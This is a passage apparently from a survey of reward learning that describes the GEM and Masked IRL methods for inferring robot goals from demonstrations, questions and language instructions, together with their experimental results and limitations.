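3. It asks the person whether this arrangement is acceptable. If it is, GEM adopts the change. Otherwise it keeps the old reward and stores the arrangement as a negative example.

Each question therefore concerns a case where two explanations of the demonstration disagree. Random questions often concern cases where both explanations give the same answer.

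Netanyahu and colleagues tested GEM on nine tasks of moving objects around a flat simulated surface. In eight tasks, a program answered the questions. The reward learned from the demonstration alone did not lead to the goal in the new test arrangements, and GEM's questions improved the reward greatly. With random questions, the method did not learn rewards that generalised. In the ninth task, three people each answered 30 questions, and GEM correctly found that only the distance between two circles mattered. Each question took about a minute because of the retraining, so one goal took around half an hour.

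GEM received the exact position of each object and had a planner that could reach any possible arrangement, so the experiments test only whether it finds the right goal. The number of possible graphs also grows quickly with the number of objects. Three objects form three pairs, which allow seven graphs with at least one connection, while ten objects form 45 pairs, which allow about 35 trillion. Netanyahu and colleagues suggest ruling out unlikely pairs in advance, or letting the person describe the task in words to guide the search.

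### Letting the instruction narrow the reward

*Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues, 2025) uses language in a similar way. In its experiments, a robot arm hands over a coffee mug near a table, a laptop and a person. A demonstration in which the arm curves around the laptop might mean "stay away from the laptop", "stay close to the person" or "move in a curve".

The state consists of 19 numbers for the position and orientation of the gripper and the positions of the objects and the person. A language model reads the instruction and marks which numbers matter. During training, the method adds random noise to each of the other numbers and penalises any change in the reward. This discourages the reward from relying on the unmarked numbers but does not delete them, which is useful because the language model sometimes marks the wrong ones. Deleting the unmarked numbers worked poorly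 when the language model chose which ones to mark.

In simulation, LC-RL needed about 4.7 times as many demonstrations as the masked version to predict equally well which of two trajectories a user would prefer. On a physical arm, the researchers used each learned reward to pick the best of a set of recorded trajectories. Measured by the true reward, the gap between the chosen trajectory and the best available one was 45% smaller for the masked version than for LC-RL.

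The instruction itself can be ambiguous. If a person says only "stay away", the system gives a language model the demonstration and the shortest path between the same two points, and asks what would explain the difference. A path that bends away from the table suggests "stay away from the table". The model's suggestions included the intended instruction 76% of the time. On new preferences, the clarified instructions improved every method the researchers tested.

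All these tests rank existing trajectories, so they don't show whether an agent trained on the reward would find ways to exploit it. The masks can't add information that the state lacks. The state's 19 numbers don't include speed, so the reward could capture "keep the mug away from the laptop" but not "carry it slowly".
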